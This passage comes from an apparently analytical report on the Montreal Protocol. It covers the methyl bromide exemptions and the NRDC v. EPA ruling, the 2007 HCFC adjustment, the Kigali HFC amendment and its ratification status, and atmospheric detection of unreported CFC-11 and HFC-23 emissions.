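| No treaty | About five times the late-1990s level by 2050, and rising | Up to four times as common by 2100 |
| 1987 treaty | Still rising, but more slowly | Up to twice as common by 2100 |
| London | Rising much more slowly from 2000 to 2040, with faster growth possible later | Not in the 1996 comparison |
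| Copenhagen | Peak around 2000, with growth possible much later | Peak increase of almost 10 per cent, around 2060 |

The 1987 treaty alone would only have postponed the damage, and most of the benefit came from the later tightening. Skin cancer rates peak about sixty years after ozone reaches its lowest point because the risk depends on the ultraviolet light a person receives over a lifetime.

The panels' accounts of the London limits differ slightly. In 1991 the chairs calculated that chlorine would peak around 2000 under those limits, but the 1999 review treated Copenhagen as the first round that would lead to a peak. The difference is probably due to HCFCs. The 1991 calculation assumed that countries would phase them out by 2040, in line with a non-binding London resolution, but the treaty set no limit on them until Copenhagen. If so, part of Copenhagen's value was that it made the promised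 phase-out binding.

The figures for a world with no treaty are the least certain. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, ran a more complete model in which production of the chemicals grew by 3 per cent a year. By 2065 the simulated world had lost 67 per cent of its 1980 ozone, and sunburning radiation in the northern summer had more than doubled. But at that rate, production in 2065 would be ten times what it was in 1987. Governments would surely have acted long before then, as the United States had in 1978 when it banned CFCs in most spray cans. Simulations like this show how dangerous the chemicals were, but they overstate what the treaty prevented because they assume that nothing else would have limited production. They also cannot separate the effect of the 1987 limits from that of the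 later ones.

A shorter simulation needs fewer assumptions about the future. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues, 2015) used the actual weather of recent years and estimated that the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40 per cent larger by 2013 without the treaty.

In the early 1990s the parties also acted on estimates that later proved partly too high and partly too low. The 1994 assessment projected that, by 1994–1997, northern middle latitudes would have lost 7.6 per cent of their winter and spring ozone since 1979. The measured loss was 5.4 per cent, according to NOAA. The projection had extended the pre-1991 trend in a straight line, which turned out to be unsuitable. Models, however, had underestimated winter and spring losses at middle and high latitudes by factors of up to three.

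The first measured effect of the cuts came from methyl chloroform, which the 1987 treaty did not cover. The combined amount of ozone-depleting gases in the lower atmosphere peaked in about 1994 and then began to fall, mainly because methyl chloroform was declining. Methyl chloroform lasts only about five years in the air, so its concentration falls soon after emissions are cut. Chlorine from CFCs was still rising slightly in 1998.

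Recovery of the ozone itself took much longer to detect because yearly swings in Antarctic weather obscured it. Instead of relying on a single total, Wang and colleagues (2025) used climate models to work out in which months and at which heights Antarctic ozone should increase as ozone-depleting chemicals decline, and how much it would vary by chance. Satellite measurements since 2005 closely matched the expected pattern, and natural variation was very unlikely to have produced the match. Under the 1987 limits, those chemicals would still have been increasing and the ozone would not have been recovering.

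## Methyl bromide and the exemptions that slowed its phase-out

The Copenhagen freeze on methyl bromide took effect in 1995. The parties then tightened it twice by adjustment, requiring developed countries to stop making and importing the gas in 2005. But more than a dozen of them had exemptions that year, and the United States was allowed to use more than a third of what it had consumed in 1991.

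### One gas for many pests

Growers inject methyl bromide about two feet into the soil before they plant, then cover the field with plastic sheets. The gas kills fungi, weeds, insects, rodents and nematodes (tiny worms, many of which attack roots). Even with the sheets in place, 50 to 95 per cent of it eventually escapes into the air, according to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*. Millers, food warehouses and ham producers also fumigate with the gas.

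No single substitute does everything methyl bromide does. Steam can sterilise soil, but it works only for some pests and soil types. Growers also use other fumigants, resistant varieties, crop rotation or heat, but what works for tomatoes in one valley may fail in another. A new fumigant also needs approval as a pesticide, and regulators can later withdraw that approval.

Methyl bromide had a very wide range of users. UNEP's *Critical use exemptions* (2004) lists the amounts the parties allowed. For 2006, they allowed the United States 2,223 tonnes for tomato fields and 1,523 tonnes for strawberry fields. For 2005, they allowed Britain 35 kilograms for spices and pappadums, and Belgium 150 kilograms for churches, monuments and ships' quarters. The CFC phase-out had depended largely on a chemical industry that could sell replacements, but to phase out methyl bromide the parties had to persuade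 thousands of farmers, who were also more likely to complain to their governments.

### From a freeze to a ban

The table gives the limits for developed countries, as a share of 1991 consumption.

| From | Copenhagen, 1992 | Adjustment of 1995 | Adjustment of 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1999 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 2001 | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 2003 | 100% | 75% | 30% |
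| 2005 | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| 2010 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Under the 1995 schedule, a developed country could have consumed 7.5 times its 1991 annual level of methyl bromide in total between 1999 and 2009. The 1997 schedule reduced that to 3.1 times. Developing countries had to freeze their use in 2002, cut it by 20 per cent in 2005 and end it in 2015. These limits applied only to parties that had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment, which 159 of 186 had done by March 2004.

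At the 1995 meeting where they agreed to phase out methyl bromide, the parties also lowered its ozone-depletion potential (ODP), the estimate of how much each tonne harms the ozone layer. This left each country's permitted tonnage unchanged.

American law was at first stricter than the treaty. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to end production of a newly listed chemical within about seven years, which meant 2001 for methyl bromide. In October 1998 Congress forbade the agency to end production before 2005, or to go further than the protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998. The act's general duty to follow the parties when they speed up a phase-out therefore no longer applied to methyl bromide, and a later adjustment would probably have needed a new statute to bind American growers.

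### How a farm sector got an exemption

The 1995 text let the parties exempt "critical agricultural uses". In 1997 they dropped the word "agricultural" (*Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*), which opened the exemption to flour mills and museums.

They also set the test for these exemptions in UNEP's *Decision IX/6*. A use is critical if going without methyl bromide would cause a significant market disruption and the user has no technically and economically feasible alternative that suits the crop and is acceptable for health and the environment. The government asking for the exemption makes this judgement first. A strawberry crop would hardly have passed the stricter test for essential uses of CFCs. As with essential uses, growers first had to cut their use and emissions as far as feasible and draw on existing stocks.

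The American request for 2005 went through the following steps:

1. In May 2002 the EPA invited growers and food companies to apply. Applicants have to submit data on how much gas they use, what alternatives would cost and what research they are doing.
2. Teams of EPA biologists and economists chose which requests to support. In February 2003 the government nominated sixteen uses, which needed about 10,000 tonnes in all.
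3. TEAP's methyl bromide committee reviewed each use. It could recommend a request, decline to recommend it, or report that it was unable to assess it.
4. The Meeting of the Parties took the decision, which in this case required an extra meeting in March 2004.
5. The EPA turned the result into a domestic rule in December 2004, days before the ban began.

A round could take three years, so growers had to predict their pests and prices far ahead. In an emergency, a government could use up to 20 tonnes just by notifying the Secretariat, and the experts reviewed the case afterwards.

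### The 30 per cent ceiling

Sixteen countries requested exemptions for about 14,000 tons of methyl bromide for 2005, and the United States accounted for nearly 70 per cent of that, according to PANNA, a campaign group against pesticides. The American request equalled 39 per cent of the country's 1991 consumption of 25,528 tonnes, while the limit for 2003 and 2004 was 30 per cent of the 1991 level. CBS News' *Impasse On Ozone Curbs* reported that the United States was therefore seeking permission to raise production by nearly 30 per cent in the year of the ban.

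The American delegation told the parties that its farmers had no substitutes. The U.S. government's *2003 Nomination for a Critical Use Exemption for Methyl Bromide* (2003) also pointed out that the country had kept consumption below the protocol's limits over the previous decade. The United States wanted exemptions that lasted several years, while the European Community wanted yearly reviews and amounts that fell each time. Britain had applied for exemptions too, but its government told Parliament that excessive critical uses should not phase the gas "back in" (Hansard (2004)).

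The parties could not agree on exemptions in Nairobi in November 2003, and called the protocol's first extraordinary meeting. Senior American officials denied talk that the United States might leave the treaty. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *1st Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (ExMOP-1)* (2004) describes the compromise, which set one cap on use and another on new production. New production could not exceed 30 per cent of the 1991 level, and anything more had to come from stocks. The United States received 8,942 tonnes for critical uses, or 35 per cent of its 1991 level, and could newly make or import 7,659 tonnes of that. Eleven countries together received just over 13,000 tonnes.

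The ceiling kept new American production from rising above the previous year's limit, but it did not reduce the amount the experts had recommended for growers. The Europeans got exemptions for one year at a time. At their next regular meeting, in November 2004, the parties added more exemptions for 2005. Italy was allowed to produce and import about 2,300 tonnes that year, Israel and Spain nearly 1,100 each, and Japan about 750.

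The quarrel also blocked a further tightening. The European Community had proposed an adjustment requiring developing countries to cut their use by 60 per cent by 2007, 75 per cent by 2009 and 95 per cent by 2012. Several of them said they could not accept new steps without knowing how long rich countries would keep using the gas, since their own farmers might lose sales to growers who still had it. The parties postponed the question, "preferably" to 2006, and never adopted the steps. This was probably the worst effect of the exemptions, because it stopped the adjustment procedure from working for the countries whose phase-out lay ahead.

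### How the exemptions shrank

EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* lists the amounts the United States requested and the amounts the parties authorised. The last column shows the gas left over from before 2005, according to the agency's inventory. All figures are shares of 1991 consumption.

| Year | Requested | Authorised | Old stock at the start of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 39% | 37% | 51% |
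| 2006 | 35% | 32% | 39% |
| 2007 | 29% | 26% | 31% |
| 2008 | 23% | 21% | 25% |
| 2009 | 19.5% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 2010 | 13.4% | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| 2011 | 9.4% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| 2012 | 4.6% | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| 2013 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.5% |

The parties never cut a request by more than about 14 per cent. Most of the decline came from the United States asking for less, as growers switched to alternatives and the EPA rejected more applications. For 2016 the EPA turned down vegetable growers in Florida and Michigan and the golf course superintendents' association, leaving only Californian strawberries and dry-cured ham. The parties allowed 235 tonnes for these two uses, less than 1 per cent of the 1991 level, according to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2015). UNEP's *Decision XXX/9* covers later exemptions, for 2019 and 2020.

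Even with the exemptions, the 1997 adjustment substantially reduced how much methyl bromide the United States could consume. It cut the total allowed between 1999 and 2009 by 4.4 years' worth of consumption at the 1991 level, and the exemptions restored at most 1.3 years' worth. Without an exemption clause, the parties might not have agreed to the 2005 phase-out date. It is harder to defend the country's continued production and imports when American companies already held 12,994 tonnes at the start of 2005, more than all of that year's critical uses.

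### Complaints about the committee

Many delegates blamed the methyl bromide committee for the size of the exemptions. Its co-chair, Jonathan Banks, told them that members gave a government the benefit of the doubt when they could not verify its information from their own expertise. This favoured applicants, because they supplied most of the facts about their own countries' farms.

The European Community wanted to protect the review from undue influence by governments and special interests. The California Strawberry Commission, a growers' body, had asked the parties directly to change its proposed amount, and the United States asked the committee to comment. The committee seemed to favour a flexible approach. When the Community objected, the committee replied that delegates had misunderstood it and that it had not suggested a change.

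The parties set up a group of 24 governments to review how the committee worked. Its agenda included members' conflict-of-interest forms (TEAP's general rules also apply to them), turnover, and the need for members with practical experience of alternatives. The United States and eight other countries stated that the experts must not apply standards the parties had not approved, and Australia praised the experts' work. Some delegates thought the committee was short of money and support, and so had to rely on what governments told it. That explanation is at least as plausible as bias, and better conflict-of-interest forms would not have given members independent data on tomato yields in Florida.

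### NRDC v. EPA

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the environmental group that had criticised the London schedule, challenged the EPA's rule for 2005 in court. It argued that the agency had broken the parties' decisions by allowing the maximum new production without subtracting the stocks, letting users without an exemption buy from those stocks, and not checking whether 8,942 tonnes was the smallest feasible amount. The EPA had also refused to publish the size of the stockpile while a lawsuit over releasing that figure was pending.

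The D.C. Circuit first dismissed the case because it thought the risk to NRDC's members trivial. On rehearing, in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), it accepted that two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would develop skin cancer because of the rule, but it ruled against NRDC on the merits. Judge Randolph reasoned that the Clean Air Act allows exemptions only as far as they are consistent with the protocol, which the Act defines to include adjustments and amendments in force. Both sides agreed that the decisions on exemptions were neither. The protocol says only that the parties will decide which uses are critical, which Randolph called an "agreement to agree". He concluded that the conditions the parties later attached filled a gap in the treaty rather than interpreting it.

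Randolph added that if such decisions were law, Congress would have handed lawmaking to an international body, or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's consent, and either would raise serious constitutional problems. He imagined a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel, followed by a meeting that agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. He wrote that nobody would think the agreement had changed American law. He concluded that governments had to enforce the decisions by negotiation, and noted that the parties had taken no action against the United States when they met to settle the 2006 exemptions.

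The narrow holding doesn't affect adjustments. Congress named them in the statute, and the court treated the 1997 phase-out date as part of the protocol without questioning it. The constitutional argument is more worrying, because a meeting also makes adjustments after ratification and without the Senate. This was the argument that caught commentators' attention, according to *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris. But there are good answers to it. The Senate approved a treaty that spells out the power to adjust and limits it to listed chemicals, and firms have to obey EPA rules made under an act of Congress, not the adjustment itself. Judge Edwards, in a separate opinion, stressed how limited the holding was.

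The ruling also left open whether the decisions bind the United States internationally. The EPA kept applying the parties' criteria, which it described as honouring American commitments. But it could now decide for itself how much of the stockpile was "available", and it counted none for 2013 and 5 per cent for 2016.

### Quarantine and pre-shipment

Since the 1992 freeze, the limits on methyl bromide, including the later ban, have excluded two uses. Quarantine treatment, such as fumigating logs against wood-boring insects, stops particular pests from entering a country or region. Exporters carry out pre-shipment treatment, such as treating nuts, within 21 days of export to meet official requirements.

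The argument for exempting these uses is that a pest arriving in a new country can do lasting damage, and that an exporter cannot change another government's import rules. But no committee reviews the amounts and no meeting approves them. The parties' main step was the requirement, in the Beijing Amendment of 1999, that countries report the quantities. In the United States, producers need no allowances to make methyl bromide for these uses, and the EPA found that it tended to cost less than the old stocks, which weakens the incentive to look for alternatives.

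In 2015 a member of the public asked the EPA to end every use of methyl bromide, after someone misused it in a residence in the US Virgin Islands. The agency replied that the protocol exempts production for quarantine and pre-shipment uses from the phase-out, and that Congress had directed the agency to do the same.

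## HCFCs in 2007 and HFCs in 2016

HCFCs replaced CFCs in air conditioners, refrigerators and foams, and HFCs then replaced both. When the parties decided to cut HCFCs faster, the treaty already limited them, so an adjustment was enough. It took effect 14 months after the first formal proposal. HFCs do not destroy ozone and were not on the treaty's list of controlled substances, so limiting them required an amendment. The amendment took effect almost ten years after the first proposal and still does not bind 22 parties.

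### HCFC limits before 2007

In 1995 the parties adjusted the HCFC cap they had set in Copenhagen. They lowered the part based on CFC consumption from 3.1 to 2.8 per cent, which would cut the invented country's cap in the earlier example from 420 to 390. They also limited the last 0.5 per cent, which developed countries could consume from 2020 to 2030, to servicing refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment that already existed in 2020.

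The same adjustments gave developing countries their first HCFC limits, and these were weak. Consumption would be frozen at its 2015 level from 2016 until 2040, when it would drop to zero. Any growth before 2015 would therefore raise a country's limit until 2040. The UNEP Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Report of the Task Force on HCFC Issues* (2007) projected that, under these rules, the world's emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals would fall until about 2025, then stay at just over 50,000 ODP tonnes a year until 2040. They would also warm the climate as much as 900 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 3.5 per cent of all greenhouse gas emissions at the time.

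In 2001 the European Community proposed that TEAP study an earlier end date, but the parties considered this premature, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *HCFC Phase Out* (2007). Developing countries strongly opposed the idea, although HCFC use in India and China was already following the path that CFC use had taken.

### What the parties changed in 2007

By 2007 nine parties had submitted six proposals for a faster HCFC phase-out, according to the Federal Register (2007), the US government's official journal. The United States submitted its proposal on 14 March, six months and three days before the meeting opened in Montreal. It proposed ending HCFCs ten years earlier, adding intermediate cuts, using an earlier baseline and removing the most ozone-depleting HCFCs first, according to EPA's *Adjustments To The Montreal Protocol Would Speed Elimination Of Ozone-Depleting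 Substances* (2007). The parties adopted an adjustment on 21 September, and it took effect on 14 May 2008.

The table gives the consumption limits before and after. For developed countries, the limits are percentages of the cap. For developing countries, the old limits are percentages of 2015 consumption, and the new ones are percentages of average consumption in 2009 and 2010.

| From | Developed, old | Developed, new | Developing, old | Developing, new |
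|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 35% | 25% | No limit | No limit |
| 2013 | 35% | 25% | No limit | 100% |
| 2015 | 10% | 10% | No limit | 90% |
| 2016 | 10% | 10% | 100% | 90% |
| 2020 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 100% | 65% |
| 2025 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 100% | 32.5% |
| 2030 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 2.5% on average |
| 2040 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The parties described this as bringing the phase-out forward by ten years for both groups. For consumption in developed countries, the change was mostly in wording. The old rules already left them only 0.5 per cent from 2020, for servicing, and the new text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex III* (2007) sets the limit at zero but still allows 0.5 per cent for servicing. The only real change was the 2010 step, which cut their total allowed consumption by the equivalent of half a year at the level of the cap. The producers' association EFCTC noted that the adjustment would make little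 difference in the European Union, which had already banned the sale and use of newly made HCFCs from 2010.

The new production limits were a bigger change, because developed countries had previously only had to freeze HCFC production, from 2004, and now had to cut it in step with consumption. The parties could do this by adjustment because the Beijing Amendment of 1999 had already limited production. But only 132 of the 191 parties had ratified that amendment by September 2007, so the production cuts did not yet apply to all of them.

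Most of the benefit came from developing countries. At the low end of the growth estimates TEAP examined, HCFC consumption would have been 78 per cent higher in 2015 than in 2005. If consumption grew at a steady rate, the old rules would have let a developing country consume about 37 times its 2009–2010 annual average between 2013 and 2039. The new rules allow about 12 times, a cut of two-thirds.

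### Climate benefits and TEAP's estimates

HCFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, which helped the proposals. The American delegation was especially keen to act on climate outside the UN climate treaty, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 19* (2007). Some delegates thought the faster phase-out would do more for the climate than for the ozone layer.

Before the meeting, TEAP had compared three schedules for developing countries. The figures show what each would save by 2050 in refrigeration and air conditioning, the sector with most of the warming emissions.

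| Schedule | Ozone-depleting emissions avoided (ODP tonnes) | Warming emissions avoided (billion tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze in 2012, end in 2040 | 75,000 | 2.9 |
| Freeze in 2015, even cuts from 2021 to 2030 | 348,000 | 13.4 |
| Freeze in 2015, even cuts from 2016 to 2025 | 468,000 | 18.0 |

Governments could see from the figures that an earlier freeze alone would achieve little and that the timing of the cuts mattered most. Under the growth assumptions above, the schedule the parties adopted falls between the last two rows. TEAP also calculated that a faster phase-out could bring the ozone layer's recovery forward by up to 3.3 years, and it recommended one to the meeting. That is closer to policy advice than the panel usually says it gives.

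The panel did not estimate costs, and it warned that most of the climate benefit depended on what replaced HCFCs. The warning was justified. A common replacement for HCFC-22 in air conditioners was R-410A, an equal mix of HFC-32 and HFC-125. The treaty now gives HCFC-22 a global warming potential of 1,810, compared with 1 for carbon dioxide. HFC-32 has a value of 675 and HFC-125 a value of 3,500, so R-410A averages about 2,088. Leaked R-410A does not harm ozone, but it warms the climate slightly more than the same amount of HCFC-22.

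This probably explains why the estimates of the climate benefit were so far apart. Delegates heard that the deal would save the equivalent of 18 to 30 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The lower figure matches TEAP's estimate for a stricter schedule than the one adopted. The higher figure matches its total for that stricter schedule plus measures the adjustment did not require, such as recovering gas from scrapped equipment. Neither subtracts the warming caused by the substitutes. *MPA Analysis US Proposal*, the US government's study of its own proposal, considered the likely substitutes and found significant benefits for ozone and "small but discernible benefits for the climate system". A week after the meeting, President George W. Bush said that the agreement would "dramatically reduce greenhouse gas emissions", according to EPA's *Recent International Developments in Saving the Ozone Layer*.

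### Why developing countries agreed

China was the largest producer of HCFCs and had been the main opponent of a faster phase-out. Kuwait called the idea unrealistic because cities in Asia were growing so fast, and Japan said that controlling leaks would do as much good. After four days of closed talks, developing countries accepted larger cuts in exchange for a baseline of 2009–2010 instead of the 2008–2009 that the United States wanted. Both 2009 and 2010 were still to come, so a country that consumed more in those years would get higher limits later.

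Money mattered at least as much. Brazil and Argentina wanted a legal link between the new limits and the Multilateral Fund. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6*, the parties agreed that the Fund's budgets would be "stable and sufficient" to meet all agreed extra costs. That is a political promise, and donors still decide the sums. In 2026 they agreed on much less than TEAP's estimate. Some observers thought the Fund also needed a new role, because its work on CFCs was nearly done.

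In some places the Fund had to pay twice, because factories it had helped switch from CFCs to HCFCs now needed help to switch again. The parties told the Fund's executive committee to change its rules on these second conversions and on factories built after 1995. They also asked the Fund to favour projects that chose substitutes with less warming effect and phased out the most ozone-depleting HCFCs first. The American proposal had also called for removing the most ozone-depleting HCFCs first, but the final deal made this a funding priority rather than a limit.

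### Using an adjustment to loosen a limit

Refrigerators and air conditioners last for decades and need refilling, so an end date for new HCFCs would force some owners to scrap working machines. In 2007 the parties therefore allowed developing countries to consume an average of 2.5 per cent of their baseline a year from 2030 to 2040, to service equipment that exists in 2030. A country with a baseline of 1,000 ODP tonnes can consume 250 tonnes in total, and could use most of it in the first few years. The allowance is still stricter than the old rules, which had allowed full consumption until 2040. IISD reports that the parties reviewed the allowance in July 2025 and left it unchanged.

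The 2018 adjustment did loosen a rule by opening the small allowances for servicing to three more uses, such as rocket engine manufacture, but the total amount allowed stayed the same. The parties gave one reason in the decision text on InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental treaties. They recalled that the schedules for HCFCs and HFCs are linked, and that countries may need flexibility if no proven and affordable alternative exists. A user with no other option might have replaced an HCFC with an HFC that warmed the climate more.

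This exemption was safer than the one for methyl bromide. Governments do not have to apply for it each year, but they cannot ask for more than the fixed percentage, and the treaty specifies the uses. Some people question whether a conference should bind states without ratification. A loosening is easier to defend against that objection than a tightening, because any party may keep stricter rules of its own.

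### From the 2009 proposals to Kigali

The phase-out of HCFCs left HFCs as the obvious replacement for many manufacturers. In 2007 the European Community, India and Indonesia said that governments should use the UN climate treaty to discuss the warming effects of HCFC cuts. This argument became the main objection to limiting HFCs under the Montreal Protocol, because HFCs harm the climate but not the ozone layer.

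Micronesia and Mauritius, both island states exposed to rising seas, proposed adding HFCs to the treaty in 2009 (The Indian Express, 2026). The United States, Canada and Mexico soon made a similar proposal. Supporters argued that HFC use was growing largely because the ozone treaty had removed the alternatives, so its parties should deal with the result. The parties could also use expert panels, customs systems and a Fund that already worked with the same refrigerator and air-conditioner factories. India, China and other developing countries resisted for years. In November 2015 the parties agreed in Dubai to work towards an amendment the following year, and they adopted one in Kigali on 15 October 2016.

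The amendment took effect on 1 January 2019. The United Nations' *Adoption of Amendment* (2016) shows that the parties had chosen this date in advance, provided at least twenty of them had ratified by then, and they reached that number in November 2017. Ratification therefore added little to the wait for the first countries, and most of the ten years went on reaching agreement. An adjustment needs no ratification, so it would have shortened only the wait after agreement. But the need for an amendment probably also made agreement harder, because governments had to decide whether the treaty should cover these chemicals before they could bargain over dates and percentages. For HCFCs, they had settled that question 15 years before the 2007 agreement.

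### Groups, baselines and warming weights

The amendment divides the parties into four groups. A country's baseline is its average HFC consumption in certain years plus a share of its HCFC baseline, to leave room for users still moving from HCFCs to HFCs. Production limits work the same way.

| Group | HFC base years | Share of HCFC baseline added | First limit | Later cuts | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
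| Most developed countries | 2011–2013 | 15% | 10% cut in 2019 | 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 85% in 2036 |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 2011–2013 | 25% | 5% cut in 2020 | 35% in 2025, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 85% in 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2020–2022 | 65% | Freeze in 2024 | 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 80% in 2045 |
| Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | 2024–2026 | 65% | Freeze in 2028 | 10% in 2032, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 | 85% in 2047 |

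The last group is mostly very hot countries, where air conditioners have to work harder and some substitutes perform less well. A separate exemption lets certain hot countries delay the limits for some equipment. All four groups keep 15 or 20 per cent of their baseline indefinitely, so this is a phase-down rather than a phase-out.

The HFC limits are in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so each gas is weighted by its global warming potential. Ozone-depleting potential would not work as the weight because it is zero for every HFC. For example, a hypothetical country in the third group might have consumed 1,000 tonnes of HFC-134a a year in 2020–2022. That gas has a global warming potential of 1,430, so it contributes 1.43 million tonnes to the country's baseline. If the country's HCFC baseline was 2,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, 65 per cent of that, converted to carbon dioxide equivalent, adds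 2.35 million tonnes, for a total of 3.78 million.

From 2024 the country could consume 2,645 tonnes of HFC-134a, more than two and a half times what it used before, or 5,604 tonnes of HFC-32. Even the 10 per cent cut in 2029 would not require it to reduce its current use. Real countries differ, but donors had a similar concern in 2026 when they objected to estimates based on baselines instead of actual consumption. The weighting rewards a change of gas as much as a reduction in use. A manufacturer that moves from HFC-134a to HFC-32 uses less than half as much of the limit per kilogram, and one that moves to an unlisted gas uses none.

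World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all parties met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). In developing countries the fall began in 2023, the first year after most of them had finished setting their baselines. Some of them may have bought or made more than they needed during the base years, so part of the fall may be a return to normal. Two years of data are too few to show how much of it will last.

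If every party meets the whole schedule, the world should be about 0.3 to 0.5°C cooler in 2100 than it would be without the limits. Making new cooling equipment more energy-efficient could roughly double the benefit.

### Who has not ratified

By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica. The 22 others were:

- in Africa, Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Libya and Sudan;
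- in the Middle East and Asia, Afghanistan, Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Myanmar, Qatar, the State of Palestine, Timor-Leste, Uzbekistan and Yemen;
- in the Americas, Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Guyana, Jamaica and Suriname;
- in Europe, Monaco and Ukraine.

The largest producers have all ratified, so the missing ratifications reduce the climate benefit only slightly for now. Several of the states that have not ratified are at war or have weak governments, and their delay is more likely due to a slow parliament or ministry than to opposition to the limits. Iran, Iraq and Qatar would have no limit until 2028 anyway. Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Ukraine and Monaco are a more serious case because they count as developed countries and would already have to keep their consumption 35 or 40 per cent below baseline.

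The missing ratifications will matter more if the parties speed up the HFC schedule, because an adjustment to the limits binds only the countries that have ratified the amendment.

### One substitute after another

Delegates in 2007 could already see the pattern. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin ended its account of that meeting with the question of "whether the next solution will also become the next problem". Each substitute was still better for the ozone layer. HCFC-22 does about a twentieth of the damage of CFC-11 per kilogram, and HFCs do none. Without HCFCs, developed countries could hardly have given up CFCs by 1996. The problems came later, when the Fund had to convert some factories again and HFC emissions grew for years with no limit under the treaty.

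HCFCs were easier to deal with than HFCs because governments had accepted a limit on them early, in 1992, when few firms depended on them. That limit was loose, but later meetings could adjust it. HFCs had no such limit. The parties knew in 2007 that HFCs would warm the climate, but by decision they could only encourage governments and the Fund to prefer other substitutes.

HFOs, the next substitutes, are already on sale. They are fluorine compounds that break down in the air within days or weeks, so they have very little effect on the climate. But some of them turn into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which persists in water, and many definitions of PFAS include HFOs. TEAP told delegates in July 2026 that it and the other two panels were still examining the evidence on how toxic TFA is. KBC reports that at the November meeting, civil society groups called PFAS pollution linked to refrigerants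 a threat to the treaty's achievements. They cited the discovery of PFAS in the Nairobi River, although that does not show that the pollution came from refrigerants.

HFOs are not on the treaty's list, and neither of its two weights measures how long a chemical stays in water or how toxic it is. If the panels conclude that HFOs need a limit, the parties will have to negotiate another amendment that includes a new way to measure the harm, then wait for governments to ratify it.

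## Emissions the panels found and the parties have not resolved

Every limit so far, including the Kigali limits on HFCs, depends on governments honestly reporting what their countries produce, import and export. Scientists can check those reports by measuring the air, and twice in the past decade they found more of a controlled gas than the reports implied. Emissions of the first gas, CFC-11, fell again within a few years, but nobody has yet established the cause of the excess HFC-23.

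### Checking reports against the air

Researchers measure a gas at remote sites, far from any factory, and use the equation from the panels' simple model, rearranged:

emissions = yearly change in the air + (amount in the air ÷ lifetime)

HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, and it stays in the air for more than 200 years. In 2023 the air held 36.8 parts per trillion of it, 0.97 more than the year before. One part per trillion throughout the atmosphere weighs about 12,400 tonnes, so the amount in the air grew by about 12,000 tonnes. Natural processes removed roughly 2,000 tonnes that year, so the world must have emitted about 14,000 tonnes. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025) used a fuller model in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* and estimated 14,200 tonnes, give or take 700.

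This total doesn't show where the gas came from. Air takes about a year to mix between the hemispheres, so a growing excess in the north points to northern sources. To locate the sources more precisely, researchers need a station downwind of the factories, where the concentration jumps whenever polluted air passes. They then use weather records to work out where that air came from. The station at Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, receives air from eastern China, the Korean peninsula and western Japan, but not from all of China.

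The method is better at detecting changes than at estimating totals. If the assumed lifetime of a gas is slightly wrong, every year's total is wrong by a similar amount, and most of the error cancels when researchers compare one year with another. CFC-11 leaks from old foam and cooling equipment for decades after production ends, so only an unexpected rise in emissions suggests that someone is making it again.

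### CFC-11

All countries had to stop making CFCs by 2010. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had fallen at a steady rate until 2012 and then at only about half that rate. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, or about a quarter, but said changes in stratospheric circulation might account for up to half of the apparent increase. Old equipment did not seem able to explain the rest, so they suspected unreported new production.

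Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from Gosan and the Japanese island of Hateruma to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in emissions to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They could not locate the source of the rest because too few monitoring stations were near other possible sources.

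China's government inspected more than a thousand firms in 2018. It found some illegal production and use, but said the quantities were far too small to account for the scientists' figures. It still closed illegal workshops, prosecuted offenders and tightened its supervision of plants that produce carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. The parties also asked the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) to investigate, and it published the *Decision XXX/3 TEAP Task Force Report on Unexpected Emissions of Trichlorofluoromethane (CFC-11)* in 2019.

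Two papers in 2021 reported that emissions had fallen, one for the world and one for eastern China. The table gives the estimates in thousands of tonnes a year, with a range of one standard deviation.

| Published | Area | Years compared | Change in CFC-11 emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | World | Before and after 2012 | Up 13 ± 5 |
| 2019 | Eastern China | 2008–2012 and 2014–2017 | Up 7 ± 3 |
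| 2021 | World | 2018 and 2019 | Down 18 ± 6, to 52 ± 10 |
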